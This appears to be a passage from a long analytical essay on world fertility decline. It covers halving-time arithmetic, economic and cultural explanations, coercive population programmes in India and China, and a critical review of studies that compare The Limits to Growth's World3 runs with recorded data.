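If a population has no migration and a fertility rate of F for a long time, each generation is F/2.1 times the size of the one before. With 30 years between generations, the time it takes to halve is

30 × ln 2 / ln(2.1 / F)

At a fertility rate of 1.4, about Europe's current rate, each generation is two thirds the size of the last. After two generations, the number is 44% of the original, and the population halves in about 51 years.

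| Fertility rate | Size of each generation relative to the last | Yearly decline | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 0.5% | 135 |
| 1.4 | 67% | 1.3% | 51 |
| 1.0 | 48% | 2.4% | 28 |
| 0.8 | 38% | 3.2% | 22 |

Low fertility compounds as fast as high fertility does. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that Thailand's population would shrink from 63 million to 2 million if fertility stayed at 0.8 children per woman for 200 years. The formula gives well under one million, so his estimate was, if anything, too high.

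These rates apply only once the larger, older generations have died, which takes decades. Italy's fertility fell below replacement in the late 1970s, but its population did not start shrinking until the mid-2010s.

A population with a steady fertility rate of 1.4 would take 30 to 50 years to shrink by the same share as England's did in about two years during the plague of 1348–50. It would take about 340 years to match the reindeer crash on St Matthew Island, which took one winter. The difference in speed is smaller for the Irish famine, whose deaths were spread over roughly six years. The population would take ten years to shrink by the same share.

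A decline caused by low fertility can also be very large. The UN projects that China's population will fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). That loss of nearly 800 million would be far larger than the death toll of any famine or epidemic so far, even though the projection assumes that Chinese people will live longer than they do today. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* calls the coming global decline the first sustained one since the fourteenth-century plague.

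It is harder for a population to recover from a decline caused by low fertility than from a famine, because low fertility leaves few young people. Births rebounded within about two years of China's famine because most women who could have children had survived, and many had put off having them. In countries whose populations have already peaked, the UN expects the number of women of childbearing age to fall by a third between 2024 and 2054, so births would probably keep falling for some time even if each woman had more children.

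## Why birth rates fell: income, culture and population policy

World population growth has slowed because women are having fewer children, and judging the die-off forecasts fairly depends on why. The warnings explain some of the decline, because they frightened governments into cutting birth rates, but much more of it would have happened anyway, which means the forecasters left out something important about how people behave.

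### The demographic transition

The demographic transition is the historical change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, and population grows quickly until birth rates follow. Frank Notestein, a demographer at Princeton, made this pattern into a general theory in 1945. Sweden, which has counted births and deaths since 1749, is a typical case.

| Period | Births per 1,000 people | Deaths per 1,000 people | Yearly growth before migration |
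|---|---|---|---|
| 1750–1800 | 34 | 27 | 0.7% |
| 1870s | 30 | 18 | 1.2% |
| 1900s | 26 | 15 | 1.1% |
| 1930s | 14 | 12 | 0.2% |

Poor countries went through the same change later and much faster. European death rates had fallen over a century or more, as food, sanitation and medicine improved. After the Second World War, vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides cut death rates in poor countries within a couple of decades. By the late 1960s, when Ehrlich and the Paddocks were writing, these countries had about 40 births and 15 deaths a year per thousand people, a gap twice as wide as Sweden's had been. Birth rates then fell quickly too. Britain took about 95 years to go from six children per woman to three, while Iran took about ten.

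Demographic transition theory describes the usual order of events, but it is much less able to explain why birth rates start to fall and at what level they stop falling. Most early versions assumed that the decline would stop near replacement level.

### Income, schooling and the cost of children

Notestein thought that life in industrial cities made large families a burden. Many people who worried about population growth therefore hoped that economic development would act as a contraceptive, as Lindert (1980) puts it in *Child Costs and Economic Development*. But development brings several changes, which affect births in different ways.

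Child survival is the simplest explanation. Parents who want three children to reach adulthood need about 4.3 births on average if 30% of children die young, but only 3.1 if 3% do. Better survival can therefore reduce births by about one per woman, or more if parents had been having extra children as insurance. It does not explain why couples who used to raise three or four children now raise one or two.

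The economist Gary Becker offered an answer in 1960. He pointed out that parents choose how much to spend on each child as well as how many to have. A simplified version of a model that David de la Croix and Matthias Doepke published in 2003 shows how this can reduce births. Each child takes up a share φ of a couple's working time, so a child costs more when the wage w is higher. Parents can also buy schooling, but a child who gets none still has some basic skill, θ. The couple spends a share γ of what it could earn on its children, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on their skills relative to their number. When wages are low, schooling isn't worth paying for, and the number of children is

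n = γ / φ

Once w passes θ / (βφ), parents start to buy schooling, and the number becomes

n = γ(1 − β) / (φ − θ / w)

Suppose each child takes 6% of the couple's working time, children get 36% of what the couple could earn, and β is 0.6.

| Wage (1 = the point where schooling starts) | Children per couple |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | 6.0 |
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.6 |

The couple always spends the same share of its potential income on children. But parents pay for each child's schooling separately, so an extra child costs more when they buy more schooling per child. Most of the fall in fertility comes early, and after that even large wage increases make little difference. With these numbers, fertility never drops below 2.4 children. World3 was also built on the assumption that births would level off as countries got richer.

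Researchers have tested how wages and schooling affect fertility by studying events that changed them for reasons unrelated to family size. In the late nineteenth century, cheap foreign grain pushed down the price of rye in Sweden while the price of butter rose. Women did most of the dairy work, so their wages rose relative to men's. The economist T. Paul Schultz estimated in 1985 that this rise explained about a quarter of the fall in Swedish fertility between 1860 and 1910. Nigeria made primary school free in 1976, and the economists Una Osili and Bridget Long found that each extra year of schooling reduced the number of births a woman had before age 25 by about 0.26. In Norway, however, raising compulsory schooling from seven years to nine led women to have children later, with no clear effect on how many they had.

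The economic explanation has become less useful in rich countries. In a 2023 survey of the economics of fertility, Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues report that several of the old statistical patterns have weakened or disappeared. For example, rich countries where more women had jobs used to have lower birth rates, but by about 2000 they tended to have higher ones.

Income cannot explain the timing of the worldwide fall either. *Population control policies and fertility convergence* (De Silva and Tenreyro, 2017) compared income and fertility in 88 countries. Richer countries had lower fertility in both 1960 and 2013, but at the same income level, women had about two fewer children in 2013 than in 1960. If the 1960 relationship between income and fertility had held, the world fertility rate in 2013 would have been about 4 children per woman instead of 2.5. The main candidates for explaining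 the difference are changes in contraception, government policy and ideas about family size.

### How small families spread

In 1963 the demographer Ansley Coale started a project at Princeton to test Notestein's theory on birth records from several hundred European provinces. His team divided the number of births among married women by the number those women would have had at the birth rates of the Hutterites, a North American religious community whose members did not limit their families. It dated the start of each province's decline to the point where this ratio had dropped by 10% and did not recover.

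European provinces were at very different levels of development when their fertility began to fall, which is evidence against industry and wealth as the cause. Fertility in France began to fall around 1800, when about 70% of working men were in farming. England's decline began in the 1890s, with about 15% in farming, and Hungary's began at about the same time, with over 70%. Outside France, most provinces started between 1890 and 1920, whether they were rich or poor. In Belgium, births fell earlier in the French-speaking south than in the Flemish-speaking north, and the same gap appeared between neighbouring villages with similar economies on either side of the language border.

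Some economists think the project missed the effect of income because its provinces were too big. A province could contain both a factory town where births were falling and farmland where they were not. In the 1990s Patrick Galloway, Eugene Hammel and Ronald Lee studied about 400 small districts of Prussia and found that economic changes within each district were associated with falling births. This weakens the Princeton finding as an argument against economic explanations, but the language borders still need an explanation.

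In *Fertility and Modernity*, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2022) tested whether small families spread from France. They compared how closely each European region's traditional language was related to French with the date when births there began to fall. Births began to fall earlier in regions with languages closer to French, even after accounting for geographic distance and development. Spolaore and Wacziarg think couples copied a new way of living from people whose culture resembled their own. Similarity in language could also reflect trade, migration or religion, so the measure doesn't show exactly what people were copying.

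A court case in 1877 gives more direct evidence. The British authorities prosecuted Annie Besant and Charles Bradlaugh for publishing a pamphlet on contraception, and newspapers covered the trial widely. Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon found that births in Britain soon started to fall. Births also fell among families of British origin in Canada and the United States, compared with neighbours of other backgrounds. These families read the same news as people in Britain, although they lived in different economies.

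The pattern has continued since then. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Are there enough babies?*, Matthew Delventhal, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Nezih Guner found in 2021 that one of the best predictors of when a country's transition begins is whether geographically or culturally close countries have already begun theirs.

### Brazil's soap operas

The best study of one such influence comes from Brazil. Fertility there fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, while the share of households with a television rose from 8% to 81%. The most popular programmes were the evening soap operas of one network, Globo. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008; journal version 2012) examined 115 of them. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one.

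Globo's signal reached different parts of Brazil in different years, so the researchers could compare the change in births after it arrived in an area with the change in areas that didn't have it yet. In any given year, a woman who could receive Globo was about 0.6 percentage points less likely to give birth, a reduction of 6%. Two more years of schooling had about the same effect. The reduction was 8% for women aged 25 to 34 and 11% for those aged 35 to 44, but insignificant for younger women, so the change came from women having their last child earlier.

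Births did not start to fall until Globo's signal arrived, and a signal in neighbouring areas had no effect, which suggests that the network did not simply go first to places where births were already falling. Broadcasting licences also often went to the government's political allies, a criterion that has little to do with family size. A rival network that showed mostly Mexican and American programmes had no significant effect, and parents in Globo areas were more likely to name children after characters in that year's soap operas. Together these results are fairly convincing evidence that the stories mattered, as well as television itself.

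Brazilian fertility halved between 1970 and 1991, so a 6% reduction would explain only about an eighth of the decline, even if it applied to every woman in the country. Women's schooling, which was also rising, explains a larger share.

### Kin, values and the second transition

The evolutionary scientists Lesley Newson and Peter Richerson theorise that new ideas on family size nearly always favour smaller families because people come to have less contact with relatives and more with friends and colleagues. Parents, aunts and grandparents have an evolutionary interest in more children being born into the family, which friends and colleagues lack. In a village, most of the people whose opinion matters to a young woman are relatives. When she moves to a town, goes to school or takes a job, she hears less encouragement to have children, and over a few generations people come to see smaller families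 as normal. In an experiment by Newson and others, women who imagined themselves as a mother advising her daughter gave more encouragement to have children than women who imagined advising a friend.

The theory would explain why births fell under different economic conditions, since roads, schools and newspapers can loosen family ties before people get rich. But role-play is weak evidence about real conversations, and almost anything that brings a woman into contact with strangers also changes her income, schooling and access to contraception.

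Ron Lesthaeghe, who did the Belgian research, and Dirk van de Kaa proposed in 1986 that Europe had entered a "second demographic transition". In the first transition, they thought, parents had fewer children to do more for each one. From the 1960s, people increasingly put their own independence and fulfilment first. They married late or lived together unmarried, and had children outside marriage or had none. Fertility fell below replacement.

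This describes Sweden and the Netherlands well, but it fits South Korea and Japan less well, which have some of the lowest fertility in the world even though few couples there have children outside marriage. Within Europe, too, countries such as Sweden and France, where more than half of births are to unmarried mothers, have had higher fertility than more traditional Italy for most of the past forty years.

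The economic and cultural explanations are largely compatible. Coale suggested in 1973 that births fall when couples regard family size as something they can choose, see an advantage in having fewer children, and know an effective way to do it. Wages and schooling mostly affect whether couples see an advantage in smaller families, while neighbours, churches and television mostly affect whether they see family size as a choice. Governments have the most influence over access to effective birth control, and from the 1950s many tried to influence it.

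### How the warnings fed population control

Fear of population growth influenced politics well before *The Population Bomb*. In 1952 John D. Rockefeller III founded the Population Council to support population research and programmes, and India started the first national programme to reduce births. Large-scale foreign funding followed in the mid-1960s, soon after the contraceptive pill and the modern coil became available. Forty countries with 58% of the world's people had an explicit policy of lowering fertility by 1976. Ehrlich and the Club of Rome gave an already large movement urgency and public support.

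Some who felt that urgency favoured compulsion. In 1968 Ehrlich argued that the United States should have backed an Indian minister's proposal to sterilise every man with three or more children by sending helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause". Wein, in *The bomb that fizzled*, quotes his warning that population control would demand "many apparently brutal and heartless decisions".

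Indian officials coerced people into sterilisation during the Emergency of June 1975 to March 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties. Her son Sanjay promoted the campaign, and state governments gave teachers, policemen and other officials quotas of people to bring in. Officials who failed could lose pay, and families who refused could lose ration cards, licences or housing. In some villages the police rounded men up. Doctors sterilised about 8 million people in the year to March 1977, about three quarters of them men. This was three times as many as the year before. The official inquiry later counted 1,774 deaths after the operations and more than 500 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people.

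Dorling writes in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* that the work of Ehrlich and his wife encouraged these sterilisations. The evidence is stronger for the influence of the general climate of opinion than for Ehrlich's own. India already had sterilisation targets in the 1960s, and foreign donors had pressed it for years to do more. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, visited during the campaign and praised the government's determination. The health minister, Karan Singh, had said in 1974 that development was the best contraceptive, but in 1976 he announced that India could not wait for development.

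The campaign contributed to Indira Gandhi's defeat in the election of March 1977, and sterilisations fell to under a million the next year. Later governments turned to sterilising women, who had less power to object, and officials worked to targets until 1996.

In China the link to Western forecasts is more direct. *Just One Child* (2008), by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, traces it through Song Jian, a leading missile scientist and an expert in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. On visits to Europe in the 1970s, including one for a 1978 conference in Helsinki, Song learned of work that applied control theory to population in the spirit of the Club of Rome's models. Economists had been attacking such models for years, but Greenhalgh argues that their criticism did not reach China along with the method.

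Song's team calculated that China's population would pass 4 billion by 2080 if women kept having three children each, but would peak at little more than a billion soon after 2000 if each couple had only one. The team put the ideal population at about 650 to 700 million. Chinese social scientists had been cut off from their fields for most of the Mao years, and few of them could challenge Song, a rocket scientist who had used a computer for his projections. In September 1980 the Communist Party asked its members to have only one child, and the limit then became compulsory for nearly everyone.

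Other scholars, including the demographers Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang, think Greenhalgh gives Song too much credit. Senior leaders had already begun to favour one child per couple in 1979, and some provinces were enforcing it. On this view, Song's figures gave a scientific justification for a policy the leaders wanted for economic reasons. Those reasons seem likely to explain why they chose it, though his projections probably helped to defeat a rival proposal to allow two children, spaced several years apart.

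In 1983 alone, Chinese doctors performed about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them forced. Local officials fined families who had an unauthorised child, confiscated their property or tore down their houses. Many parents who were allowed only one or two children aborted girls to make sure they had a son. By the mid-2000s, about 120 boys were born in China for every 100 girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105. The UN's projection of China's population in 2100 is close to the number that Song considered ideal.

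### Did the warnings prevent a die-off?

Defenders of the 1970s forecasts often say that people prevented the disaster by acting on the warnings. Dorling, who is critical of Ehrlich overall, credits *The Population Bomb* with helping to make contraception available around the world.

De Silva and Tenreyro make the strongest case that population programmes mattered. Countries with stronger programmes had larger falls in fertility, even after allowing for income, schooling, urbanisation and mortality. They think the programmes also explain why countries with very different economies ended up with similarly low fertility. The early programmes mostly handed out contraceptives and achieved little where couples wanted many children. Governments then tried to change how many children people wanted. Indonesia published a pamphlet about the acceptance of family planning in Islam, Hinduism and Christianity,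 Bangladesh broadcast a television drama, and South Korea told couples to "stop at two, regardless of sex".

According to a summary by the American Economic Association, fertility fell most in countries that had an explicit policy to lower it in 1976. But governments adopted these policies where fertility was highest and had the most room to fall. It is also hard to separate the effect of a policy from the effect of people beginning to want smaller families. De Silva and Tenreyro accept that the causal effect is difficult to estimate. Using a later model, they found in *The Fall in Global Fertility* (2020) that fertility would have fallen without the programmes, though much more gradually.

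Across countries, population policy was only loosely related to changes in birth rates. The figures below are children per woman and come from UN estimates, except those for Brazil, which La Ferrara and colleagues report from census data.

| Country | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 | Strong pressure from the early 1970s, one-child policy from 1980 |
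| Brazil | 5.8 | 4.4 | 2.9 (1991) | 2.3 | No policy to reduce births |
| Thailand | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 | Voluntary family planning |
| India | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 | Sterilisation targets, with force in 1975–77 |
| Bangladesh | 6.9 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | Mostly voluntary, with home visits |

China's steep fall in fertility came before the one-child policy. It accounts for roughly two thirds of the fall in world fertility in the 1970s, because about a fifth of the world's women lived in China. A government campaign with the slogan "later, longer, fewer" drove much of the fall, and local officials often used compulsion. Premier Zhou Enlai's government wanted fewer births so that its economic plans would be achievable. It is very unlikely to have been acting on Western warnings, because the Chinese delegation to the 1974 World Population Conference dismissed talk of a population explosion as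 a false alarm.

China's government long claimed that its birth limits had prevented 400 million births, a figure that Wein repeats for the one-child policy. The calculation assumes that Chinese fertility would otherwise have followed its earlier trend, and it starts in the 1970s, before the one-child policy began. Thailand reached nearly the same fertility rate as China by 2000 without limiting anyone to one child. When China allowed all couples a second child in 2016, births rose briefly and then fell below their level under the old limits, so by then few couples wanted more children than the rules had allowed.

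Brazil's military government was more interested in settling remote areas than in preventing births, and advertising contraceptives was illegal for a time. Women bought the pill in pharmacies or asked doctors to sterilise them, often during a caesarean. Private family planning groups with foreign funding helped, so the population movement played some part, but fertility fell by more than half without a government programme to reduce it.

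The best experimental evidence on family planning services comes from Matlab, a poor rural area of Bangladesh. From 1977 a research centre sent local women to visit every married woman in about 70 villages, roughly once a fortnight, and offer a choice of contraceptives. About 80 other villages had only the ordinary government service. In the visited villages, contraceptive use rose from under 10% to about a third within two years, and fertility was soon about a quarter lower than in the others. Most of the women visited could not read, and their incomes had hardly changed, so a good service can reduce births before a country develops. However, fertility also fell steeply in the comparison villages over the next two decades, and most of the total decline was common to both groups.

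The economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1994 that programmes like this matter little at the national level. He found that the number of children women said they wanted accounted for about 90% of the differences in fertility between countries, and that the availability of contraception explained very little of the rest. He also calculated that each birth prevented in Matlab had cost more than a year's average income in Bangladesh. Critics such as the demographer John Bongaarts replied that women may adjust the number of children they say they want to the number they have, and that a programme can change their wishes, as the slogans were meant to do. These objections are reasonable, but they do not explain the fall in Brazil's birth rate. Pritchett seems right that in most places women first wanted fewer children, and programmes then helped them act on that wish sooner.

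Bongaarts and two colleagues estimated in 1990 that without family planning programmes the developing countries would have had 412 million more people that year, making the world population about 8% larger. Food supply per person rose by about 8% between 1970 and 1990, so even if farmers had grown nothing extra for the additional people, the average person would have had about as much food as in 1970. Some regions would have suffered, and the population difference would have grown to several billion by 2100. But the extra people could not have caused the die-off that Ehrlich expected in the 1970s and 1980s. Better harvests had prevented it by 1990, when most of the programmes' effect was still to come.

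### Falling births among poorer women

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, whose estimate of world fertility is a little below the UN's, find that the latest fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Until recently, demographers could still associate very low fertility with rich countries. Fernández-Villaverde told Derek Thompson that Guatemala's fertility fell from about 3.9 children per woman in the mid-2000s to 1.9 or less, and that in 2024 the fertility of Black Americans fell below that of non-Hispanic white Americans for the first time. In 2001 he expected economic development to bring Colombia's fertility to 1.7 or 1.8 by 2026, but it is about 1.1.

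Rising income cannot easily explain how far birth rates have fallen in many middle-income countries. If parents have fewer children because their time has become more valuable, births should fall most where wages are highest. In the simple economic model, fertility also levels off above two children per woman, and these countries are now well below that.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950. The model treats each country's fertility as a combination of a worldwide pattern and a national trend. The worldwide pattern peaked in 1978 and has fallen since, but national trends now account for most of the decline. Of the national trends, 219 point downwards, and none has levelled off.

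They considered three popular explanations. They thought smartphones may have sped up the fall but did not start it. Expensive housing makes renters poorer but owners richer, so its effect could go either way. They accepted the third explanation, changing preferences and social norms, mostly by elimination. They then proposed a broader cause, which they call modernity. In a society of large organisations and formal qualifications, children need long and costly schooling, which makes a third child expensive. People without children can also live normal lives, and women's roles outside the home have changed faster than men's roles inside it. Fernández-Villaverde (2026) makes the same argument for a wider audience in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*.

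Small changes in the size of individual families can substantially lower the average number of children per woman. If half the women in a group that averages 1.8 children have one child fewer, the average falls to 1.3. Many families stop at one child instead of two, and some women have none.

The weakness of this idea is that almost any fall in births would fit it. Nobody has measured modernity separately from the schooling, jobs and city life that go with it, and since it has spread nearly everywhere, few countries are left for comparison. Its authors call it speculative. Their statistical model does little to test it, because one cause that reached different countries in different years would show up as many separate national trends.

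Birth control is one such cause. In Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, Tyler Cowen suggests that it could explain the peak in 1978, with delays, because contraception is harder to get in practice than people often assume. Recent evidence from Uruguay gives this some support. Its public health service began to offer free contraceptive implants in the mid-2010s, and births then fell by about a fifth in a few years. Researchers there attributed about a third of the drop among young women to the implants. Unplanned births have been most common among poor, young and less educated women, so better contraception would reduce births most in these groups. Contraception does less to explain why more women now say they want no children. Thompson cites a Chinese survey in which the share of young women who wanted no children rose from about 5% in 2012 to 47% in 2023.

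In *The Downside of Fertility* (2025), Claudia Goldin, a Harvard economist who won the Nobel prize in 2023, offers a more specific version of the argument about men and women. She thinks that women often gain from giving up traditional roles, while men often gain from keeping them. A woman who doubts that a husband will share the work at home may put off having children until it is too late, or decide against it. Unlike modernity in general, this explanation can be tested, because it predicts that births should be lowest where women's opportunities have grown quickly and men do little housework. South Korea, Japan and Italy fit well. The Nordic countries are harder to explain, because men there do much more at home and births have still dropped sharply since about 2010.

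*Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) puts more weight on "shifting priorities", meaning that work, leisure and other ways of spending money have become more attractive and parenthood less central to adult life. It cites rising childlessness from one generation of women to the next as a sign that the change has deeper causes than a bad economy or a housing shortage in any one year.

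Part of the recent fall may also come from women having children later, which lowers births for some years even if each woman eventually has as many as before. In Latin America and among Black Americans, teenage births have fallen especially fast, and some of those young women will have children in their thirties. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound from this. Women now in their early twenties will not finish having children until the late 2040s.

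## Fifty years of comparing The Limits to Growth with the record

Population growth has slowed because women are having fewer children. Yet since 2008 several researchers have concluded that the world is following the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, in which growth ends because more people die. They are partly right, since population, food and industrial output stayed fairly close to that run for decades. It is harder to judge what this implies about the decline that comes next in the model.

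### Which run fits best?

The first full comparison came from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, set data for 1970 to 2000 on eight quantities beside three runs from the 1972 book. These were the standard run, the stabilised world, and the run that combined all the technical improvements, which he called "comprehensive technology". He looked at the gap between model and data in 2000, at how fast each was changing, and at the typical error over the whole period:

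typical error = √(average of (model − data)²) ÷ average of the data

An error of 0.2 means the model is usually off by about a fifth of the average value. These are the gaps he found for 2000, where a plus sign means the model is too high.

| | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | +15% | +5% | −30% |
| Death rate | +40% | −10% | 0% |
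| Food per person | −5% | +100% | +25% |
| Industrial output per person | +5% | +35% | +10% |
| Services per person | −5% to +30% | +35% to +80% | +45% to +90% |
| Resources remaining | −25% to −5% | 0% to +30% | −10% to +20% |
| Pollution | +15% | −55% | −55% |

Turner judged the standard run by far the best fit, and he was right about the economy. The technology run projected twice as much food as people really had, but it was closer than the standard run on births and deaths, which determine whether a population dies off.

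Turner's *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014) extended the data to 2010, although its industrial figures stopped in 2007, before the financial crisis. Turner again found that the standard run fit the data best, and warned that the early stages of collapse could come within a decade or might already be under way.

*Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst 2020), a Harvard master's thesis that Turner supervised, repeated the comparison with data mostly up to 2016–2018. Branderhorst then published it as a journal article under the name Gaya Herrington. Herrington (2021) used the 2004 version of World3 and added the run with doubled resources, in which pollution causes the collapse. She classed a run as a close fit for a quantity if its value was within 20% of the data and its rate of change was within 50% of the real rate, then counted how often each run came closest.

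| Times each run fitted best | Standard run | Doubled resources | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world | No close fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, 1972 model | 6 | not tested | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Branderhorst, 1972 model | 3 | not tested | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Herrington, 2004 model | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Ties count for every run involved, so the rows add up to more than the number of quantities.

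The standard run lost its lead within five years, even in the version of the model that Turner had used. In the 2004 version, a run without a collapse scored highest, though seven against six is no real difference. That run lets technology improve by up to 4% a year, which largely answers the objection that World3 allowed only one-time improvements. The cost of the technology eventually brings a moderate decline in living standards. Herrington left open whether a collapse was coming, but many headlines about her article did not. The Club of Rome, which had sponsored the original study, also publicised her work in *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021).

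### Adjusting the model to match the data

Nebel, Kling and colleagues, in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), went further and changed World3 itself. They picked 35 of its parameters, the fixed numbers that someone has to choose before running it, and wrote a program to find better values:

1. Start from the run with doubled resources.
2. Try a range of values for each parameter, at first between half and one and a half times its starting value, and run the model each time.
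3. Keep the value that gives the lowest total error against eight data series, with population counting most.
4. Repeat with a finer range until the error stops falling.

The total error fell 18%, from 0.3318 for the 2004 standard run to 0.2719. Most of the improvement came from industrial output, pollution and services, while three of the eight series fitted worse than before.

| Error in each series | 2004 standard run | Recalibrated run |
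|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | 0.806 | 0.474 |
| Pollution | 0.675 | 0.337 |
| Services | 0.929 | 0.619 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.462 | 0.343 |
| Food per person | 1.059 | 1.108 |
| Resources | 0.703 | 0.757 |
| Human welfare | 0.089 | 0.178 |

The researchers compared yearly rates of change for food, industry, services, pollution and resources, because the model and the data use different units. An error of 1.1 for food therefore means the model's yearly change was typically wrong by more than the average change. Human welfare, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, fitted twice as badly after the adjustment.

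Some of the new parameter values are strange. The largest listed change is in the lifetime of industrial machinery, from 2 years to 15. The 2 is probably a slip, since the original World3 uses 14 years, which matches its wear of about 7% a year. The real change would then be under 10%. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116 (the text of the article gives 112). The researchers measured pollution by carbon dioxide, which enters the air as soon as someone burns the fuel, so a delay of more than a century has no obvious physical meaning. The program apparently lengthened the delay to slow the growth of pollution. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to an impossible 102%.

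With 35 adjustable parameters and eight fairly smooth series, many combinations will fit about equally well, as Nebel and colleagues found. Their search ended with 30% more resources than in the standard run when it began from the doubled stock, and with slightly less than the standard stock when it began from that. The data therefore don't determine how much the world had to begin with, which matters most for a collapse through resource exhaustion.

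All their versions still ended in overshoot and collapse, and they took this as a sign that the result is robust. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the program adjusted individual numbers and left the model's curves unchanged, including the one that makes extraction require more and more capital as resources run down.

### The predicted dates

In Turner's account of the standard run, industrial output per person falls steeply from about 2015, the death rate rises from about 2020, and population shrinks by about half a billion per decade from about 2030. As a test, the Australian economist John Quiggin, in *Is global collapse imminent?* (2014), invited anyone who agreed with Turner to predict a fall of at least 5% in world industrial output per person in or about 2015, followed by further sharp falls.

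One reader complained that it was unfair to hold a 1972 model to a single year. Quiggin replied that Turner had given the year himself, in his abstract. The reader also had a point, since the 1972 book warned readers not to trust the timing of its graphs. But output did not fall in 2015 or a few years later. By 2023, manufacturing output per person was about 16% higher than in 2015, according to UN figures.

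Nebel and colleagues recalibrated the model, which moved the wider collapse to between 2024 and 2030, with industrial output peaking at about the time they were writing. They saw signs of this collapse in the data. The UN's Human Development Index had fallen since 2019, its education index had fallen in 2021, and the world's death rate had risen in 2020. The pandemic explains all three changes, which have since reversed.

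About half of that window has now passed, and the record so far looks like this:

- **Industrial output.** World industrial production grew by roughly 2% in 2024 and somewhat faster in 2025. Population grew by about 0.85% a year, so output per person was still rising.
- **Food.** The record cereal harvest of 2025 came to about 3 billion tonnes, or some 365 kilograms per person, slightly more than in 2023.
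- **Deaths.** The UN's world figures for these years are short-range projections, which could not register a sudden rise. Countries that publish death records quickly show no rise beyond the effect of ageing. Life expectancy reached record highs in 2024 in both the United States and the European Union, at about 79 and 82 years.

Rich countries would probably feel a food or resource crisis last, so their death records are only partly reassuring. Industrial figures are a better test, because industry fails first in World3. The data for 2024 and 2025 show no sign of a collapse, but one could still begin before 2030, and full-year figures for 2026 will not come out until 2027.

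Nebel and colleagues cautioned against relying on the timing of the peak, and said that the model's relationships hold only while growth continues. Turner's results also cast doubt on the timing. Vermeulen and de Jongh had changed three parameters by 10% each and reported no collapse. Turner reran their test and found that the collapse was delayed, with industrial output per person staying level for decades before it fell. If changes that small can move the collapse by decades, the model can't date it to within six years.

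### Why a good fit is weak evidence of decline

Nearly all the years that these researchers compared lie in the growth phase of the model. Herrington notes that the runs hardly separate before 2020, and the doubled-resources and technology runs are especially close. The first collapses and the second does not, so data that fit both equally well cannot show which is coming. In terms of odds:

odds of collapse after seeing the data = odds before × (chance of such data if collapse is coming ÷ chance of such data if it is not)

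Data that are about equally likely under two hypotheses don't change the odds between them. Von Foerster's doomsday equation is a useful warning, because it kept matching world population long after its main assumption had failed.

Turner's best argument that the fit supports World3 is that everything in the model affects everything else, so a serious flaw in one part should have produced errors in several others. The argument has some force, because the 1972 team could not adjust the model to later data and it still came close on several series at once. But those series mostly rose smoothly, and simply continuing the trends of 1970, with growth gradually slowing, might have done as well. None of these studies compared World3 with such a baseline.

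By the late 2010s a few of the model's curves had begun to turn, so the data could for the first time have confirmed that a die-off was approaching, but they did not. In all four runs that Branderhorst tested, the death rate had begun to rise slightly and food per person had begun to fall. Real death rates were still falling, and real food supply was still rising when her food data ended in 2013. By one measure, industrial output per person had also turned down in the standard run, while the real figure was growing.

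### The measures of resources and pollution

Collapse in the standard run depends on how much of the world's resources remain. Nobody knows that figure, so Turner used two estimates of the original stock of energy. The lower one, 60,000 exajoules, includes oil, gas, uranium and some coal. The higher one, 150,000 exajoules, counts coal much more fully. The share of the stock remaining in 2000 was 76% on the lower estimate and 91% on the higher. The lower estimate comes closer to the standard run and the higher one matches the technology run very well, so which run the data seem to support depends largely on the estimate used. Turner calculated in 2008 that even on the lower estimate, extraction would not begin to take noticeably more capital until about 2030.

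In 2014 he tried to check the mechanism directly. The energy return on an oil field is the energy it yields divided by the energy spent on getting it. If machines in the energy business use about as much energy as machines elsewhere, then

share of capital used for extraction ≈ 1 ÷ energy return

Published estimates put the energy return at 10 to 20 units for each unit invested, so obtaining energy takes 5% to 10% of the energy produced. World3 assigns the same share of industrial capital to obtaining resources until half the resources are gone. Turner concluded that the mechanism behind the model's collapse was visible in the real world.

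But that part of the curve is harmless. The shares that bring on collapse, 20% and then 50%, would mean energy returns of 5 and 2. His evidence also covered only oil. In 2008 he accepted that replacing fossil fuels with renewable energy would be roughly the same, in World3, as having unlimited resources, though he added that the speed and efficiency of energy supply might still be a constraint.

Nebel and colleagues in Cologne used an even weaker measure of resources, the yearly change in fossil fuel consumption, which shows how fast people are burning fuel but not how much is left.

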